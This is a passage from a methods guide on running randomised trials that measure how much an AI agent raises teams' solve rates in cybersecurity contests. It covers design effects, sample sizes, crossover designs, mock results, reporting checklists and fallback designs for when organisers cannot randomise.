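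1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of results per team. The within-team correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between teams. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.3 = 7.9. Dividing 1,440 by 7.9 leaves about 182 effective observations per arm.

A standard formula gives the number of effective observations that each arm needs to detect a rise in the solve rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

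*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 20% to 33%, *n* is about 180, so 60 teams per arm are just enough. The table shows what other designs could detect from the same 20% starting point:

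| Teams per arm | Challenges | Design effect | Effective observations per arm | Solve rate with AI that the trial could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 7.9 | 61 | 43% |
| 60 | 12 | 4.3 | 167 | 34% |
| 60 | 24 | 7.9 | 182 | 33% |
| 60 | 48 | 15.1 | 191 | 33% |
| 120 | 24 | 7.9 | 365 | 29% |

Doubling the number of teams doubles the number of effective observations, while doubling the number of challenges adds only nine effective observations. However many challenges a team attempts, its results are worth at most 1/ρ independent observations, which is 3.3 here, and with 24 challenges each team already provides 3.0. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues, 2017) describes the same diminishing returns in medicine. The organiser still sets 24 challenges, six in each of the four difficulty tiers, because one or two unusual challenges could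 decide the result for a smaller tier.

The correlation (ρ) of 0.3 is an assumption, and the calculation depends heavily on it. Campbell and colleagues say that ρ is often below 0.05 in cluster trials, but those clusters usually contain different people, such as the patients of one clinic. In a contest, the same three people produce all 24 results. A correlation of 0.3 means that teams averaging 20% would have scores with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, which the organiser can check in a pilot. The smallest rise the trial could detect would be to 28% if ρ were 0.1 and to about 37% if it were 0.5.

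Stricter standards would require a larger trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI's effects, and detecting the 13-point rise at that level would take about 100 teams per arm. It also advises researchers without earlier results to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. In this contest, 0.4 standard deviations is about 10 points, and detecting an effect of that size would take nearly 100 teams per arm even at the 5% level. The organiser can recover some precision with little extra effort by adjusting for the teams' scores in a qualifying test. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with contest scores, 60 teams with the adjustment give the same precision as about 94 without it.

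Even 180 teams, or 540 people, is a lot to recruit. The 16 studies covered in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a median of 110 participants, about a fifth as many.

If each person works alone and the only result is whether they complete an attack chain, the trial doesn't need a design effect, but it gets much less information from each participant. Detecting a rise in the completion rate from 20% to 38% takes just under 100 people per arm. If about 20% of the novices in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues finished the easiest chain without AI, the trial would have needed nearly 200 novices to detect its 18-point gap reliably, which is more than its total number of participants across both skill tiers.

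### Before the event

Four months before the event, the organiser registers the plan, which sets the smallest gain that would matter to the sponsor at 5 percentage points. A trial of this size can't show that the gain is below 5 points, because even if both arms scored 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 8 points.

The challenge designers write 48 challenges and test them on human-only and AI-augmented pilot teams. The organiser then chooses 24, keeps some of the others as reserves, and registers a cryptographic hash of the files.

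Registration opens two months before the event. Every team has three members, so that no team benefits from extra labour. Three is also the maximum that Xi and colleagues allowed at CSAW. Each team agrees to compete in whichever arm it is assigned. The organiser accepts 200 teams for 180 places, expecting some to drop out.

Two weeks before the event, every member takes a supervised test of security skill without AI and a separate test of skill with AI. The organiser combines the members' scores by a rule fixed in the plan. Teams are later divided into four groups by skill. Campbell and colleagues generally prefer such groups to matched pairs of clusters, partly because good matching factors are hard to find.

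In the last week, the organiser tests the challenges against the newest available agent and replaces any that have become too easy. The supplier freezes the model version so every team gets the same one. Each team in the two AI arms may spend up to $200 on model fees, which limits the total to $24,000.

### The two days

| Time | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 | Teams check in, and reserve teams fill empty places | Teams that never arrive don't enter the lottery |
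| 09:00 | The organiser forms four skill groups of 45 teams and draws 15 from each group for each arm | Skill is balanced between the arms |
| 09:30 | Every arm gets two hours of training and rehearsal | AI teams don't get extra preparation |
| 12:00 to 18:00 | Teams attempt the first 12 challenges | Three come from each tier |
| 18:00 | Those challenges close for good, and the laptops stay in the building | Overnight help with them is useless |
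| Day 2, 10:00 to 16:00 | Teams attempt 12 new challenges | Three come from each tier |
| 16:30 | Everyone completes an anonymous survey, and randomly chosen teams from each arm give interviews | The organiser can estimate undeclared AI use |

The organiser forms four equal groups by splitting the 180 teams at the median security score, then splitting each half at its own median AI-skill score. The lottery program uses public random numbers released at a time announced in advance.

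The overnight break is a weak point in a supervised event. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, notes that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools "after hours". A player could describe an unfinished challenge to a chatbot and return with the answer. Closing the first 12 challenges prevents this, although players can still study general techniques overnight.

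The event uses 12 rooms with 15 teams in each, and a second lottery assigns four rooms to each arm. Separate rooms stop human-only teams from overhearing an agent's solution. If each arm had a single hall, a network failure in one hall could look like an effect of AI. Campbell and colleagues warn against trials with one cluster per arm for a similar reason. Supervisors rotate between rooms so no arm has stricter supervision.

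All teams use the same kind of laptop with the same ordinary tools and restricted internet access. Teams in the AI arms use the agent through an on-screen panel. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a "placeholder" with the same layout and the AI switched off. Otherwise, a better interface could account for part of the gap between the arms. Software records every message to the agent, and supervised teams also log their interventions.

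Every team receives the same fee, and each arm has the same three cash prizes. The prizes are small because *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that performance bonuses can tempt people to break the rules. Teams that admit a breach in the survey face no penalty. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested a similar amnesty, but would then exclude the data of people who admitted a breach. In this trial, those teams' data stay in their assigned arm.

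If a technical fault affects one team, that team gets the lost time back, and if it affects everyone, the session is extended for all. Somebody who can't see the scores makes these decisions. After the event, the organiser gives the human-only teams access to the agent, as the guidelines suggest, because they went without it for the trial.

### Mock results and what they justify

Analysts receive the data with the arms labelled X, Y and Z. They calculate each team's score and then the average for each arm, following the intention-to-treat rule. The statistical model with separate effects for each tier is a secondary analysis. Suppose the solve rates are these:

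| Challenges | Human-only | Restarts only | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (easiest) | 48% | 62% | 70% |
| Tier 2 | 24% | 38% | 44% |
| Tier 3 | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| All 24 | 21% | 31% | 36% |

The main contrast is 36% − 21% = 15 percentage points, or between three and four extra challenges per team. With a within-team correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. The whole interval lies above the 5 points the sponsor cared about, and the *p*-value is about 0.001, which also meets the stricter 0.5% standard.

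These results justify the following conclusion, provided the report names the model, harness and date: "Among teams of three attempting 24 new challenges over two days, assignment to a supervised agent raised the solve rate by an estimated 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 24), compared with ordinary tools and no generative AI." The claim applies to teams like those in the trial, which did not test whether professionals would gain as much in penetration tests.

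Supervised teams scored 5 points higher than restarts-only teams, with an interval from about −5 to 15. This does not show that people add nothing to an agent, because supervision could lower scores slightly, have no effect, or raise them by as much as the 15 points in the main contrast. Narrowing the interval from ±10 points to ±5 would take about 225 teams in each of the two arms.

Even the main result needs a second trial with new teams and challenges. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the original effects.

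### A crossover with fewer teams

In a crossover trial, as in the rotated design for penetration tests, each team works both with and without AI, on different challenges. This design needs fewer clusters (here, teams) than a parallel trial, as *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025). Much of the uncertainty in the parallel trial comes from differences between teams, and these largely cancel out when the organiser compares each team with itself.

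The reduction in teams depends on how strongly teams' ability without AI correlates with their ability with it. If each team attempts 12 challenges in each condition and the correlation is 0.7, about 27 teams would give the same precision as the 120 in the two main arms of the parallel trial. The trial would need 38 teams if the correlation were 0.5, and 11 if it were perfect. McKenzie and colleagues note that the usual formulas can underestimate the number needed when there are few clusters, so 32 is a safer choice than 27.

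The organiser prepares two sets of 12 challenges, matched by category and tier, and randomly gives half the teams each order:

| Teams | Day 1, set A | Day 2, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 teams | With AI | Without AI |
| 16 teams | Without AI | With AI |

All teams attempt the same tasks on the same day, so no team can pass solutions overnight to one that hasn't seen the tasks yet.

This order also cancels differences between the days. Suppose AI adds 13 points and teams do 8 points worse on day 2 because set B is harder. The first group scores 33% with AI and then 12% without it, a gap of 21 points. The second group scores 20% without AI and then 25% with it, a gap of 5 points. The two gaps average 13 points, which is the true effect of AI. General practice, which raises everyone's scores on day 2, cancels out in the same way.

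Carry-over from AI use does not cancel out. If the first group learns techniques from the agent that add 6 points to its day 2 score, it solves 18% without AI instead of 12%. The gap between its scores with and without AI shrinks to 15 points, and the average gap falls to 10. The bias can also go the other way if people who relied on the agent on day 1 work less carefully without it on day 2.

McKenzie and colleagues call crossovers unsuitable for treatments with lasting effects, such as educational ones. People can learn from an agent that explains its work, and a longer break between the days wouldn't make them forget what they had learned. The organiser can't reliably detect this carry-over either, because with two periods it looks the same as AI helping more on one day than on the other. The parallel design is therefore better for students and beginners. A crossover makes more sense for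 experienced testers, who are scarce and probably learn less from one day with an agent.

### A minimum reporting list

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives medicine's current general checklist for reporting trials, which has 30 items and replaces the 2010 version. Campbell and colleagues' extension for cluster trials builds on the older version, but its additions still apply to a contest that assigns teams.

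Researchers often omit the information needed to check a sample size. *Inadequate reporting of sample size calculations in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 166 trials and found that only 34% reported all the key elements of the calculation. Only 12% gave both the within-cluster correlation they had assumed and the one they observed. The second figure is particularly useful to the next organiser, who would otherwise have to guess. For an AI contest, a report should include at least the following:

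| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Design | The arms, why the organiser assigned teams instead of individuals, and the skill groups |
| Plan | Where and when the organiser registered it, and every later change with its reason |
| Participants | Who could enter, and each arm's security skill and experience with AI |
| AI arms | Model version, harness, dates, spending limit, and what people were allowed to do |
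| Human-only arm | Permitted tools, and how supervisors enforced the rule |
| Challenges | Number, categories and tiers, how the organiser graded them, and any removals |
| Lottery | Who ran it, when, and with what program and random numbers |
| Sample size | Expected solve rates, significance level, power, and the within-team correlation, both assumed and observed |
| Flow | Teams and people that registered, arrived, entered the lottery, left early and entered the analysis, for each arm |
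| Main result | Each arm's solve rate, the difference, and its confidence interval |
| Other results | Solve rates by tier and skill group, and whether the organiser planned each analysis |
| Departures from the rules | Estimated undeclared AI use, interventions, technical faults and safety stops, for each arm |
| Interests | Funding, free model access, and who could delay or block publication |
| Materials | Team-level data, analysis code and challenge files, or the reason for withholding them |

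The participant flow should count people as well as teams, as *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends for dropouts, because a team of three that loses two members still counts as one team in the analysis even though it has lost most of its labour.

### If the organiser cannot randomise

Some organisers have to let teams choose whether to use AI, because players would refuse a lottery or the contest already has separate AI and human-only categories. They may still be able to run a partial lottery. If 60 teams want the agent and the budget covers 30 accounts, drawing lots for the accounts creates a small randomised trial among the teams that wanted AI. Paskov and colleagues also describe the gradual release of a new product as an opportunity for research. If a company gives an agent to its testing teams in batches, in an order unrelated to their skill, researchers can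 compare teams that have it with teams still waiting.

Without either option, the organiser can run one shared online event. Suppose 60 teams of three register, take the qualifying test and then choose whether to use the AI agent. All teams spend two hours on six challenges without AI. They then attempt the same 18 further challenges under the same time limit, with the agent available only to the teams that chose it. This costs much less than the full trial because it needs no venue or supplied laptops, but the organiser has less control over undeclared AI use.

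Before seeing any contest results, the organiser matches each AI-augmented team with a human-only team that has similar scores for security skill and skill with AI. The plan sets the largest difference allowed within a pair. If 22 teams choose the agent, perhaps 18 will have a match. The report should describe the other four, since the comparison leaves them out and they may be unusually strong.

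Suppose the matched teams get these results:

| Round | Chose the agent | Chose no AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six challenges, nobody uses AI | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| Next 18 challenges, one side uses AI | 44% | 30% | 14 points |

In the first round, the teams that chose the agent scored 4 points higher even without it, despite the matching. Subtracting that from their second-round lead leaves 10 points as a rough estimate of what the agent added. This method, which economists call difference in differences, assumes that the lead would have stayed at 4 points without AI. That would be wrong if, for example, teams that chose the agent saved their effort for the second round. With only 18 pairs, the estimate's margin of error would probably exceed 10 points either way.

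The organiser could then report: "Teams that chose an agent improved by 10 points more than similar teams that chose to work without AI. Differences in motivation, preparation or undeclared AI use may explain some or all of this gap." The second sentence belongs in the press release as well as the full report.
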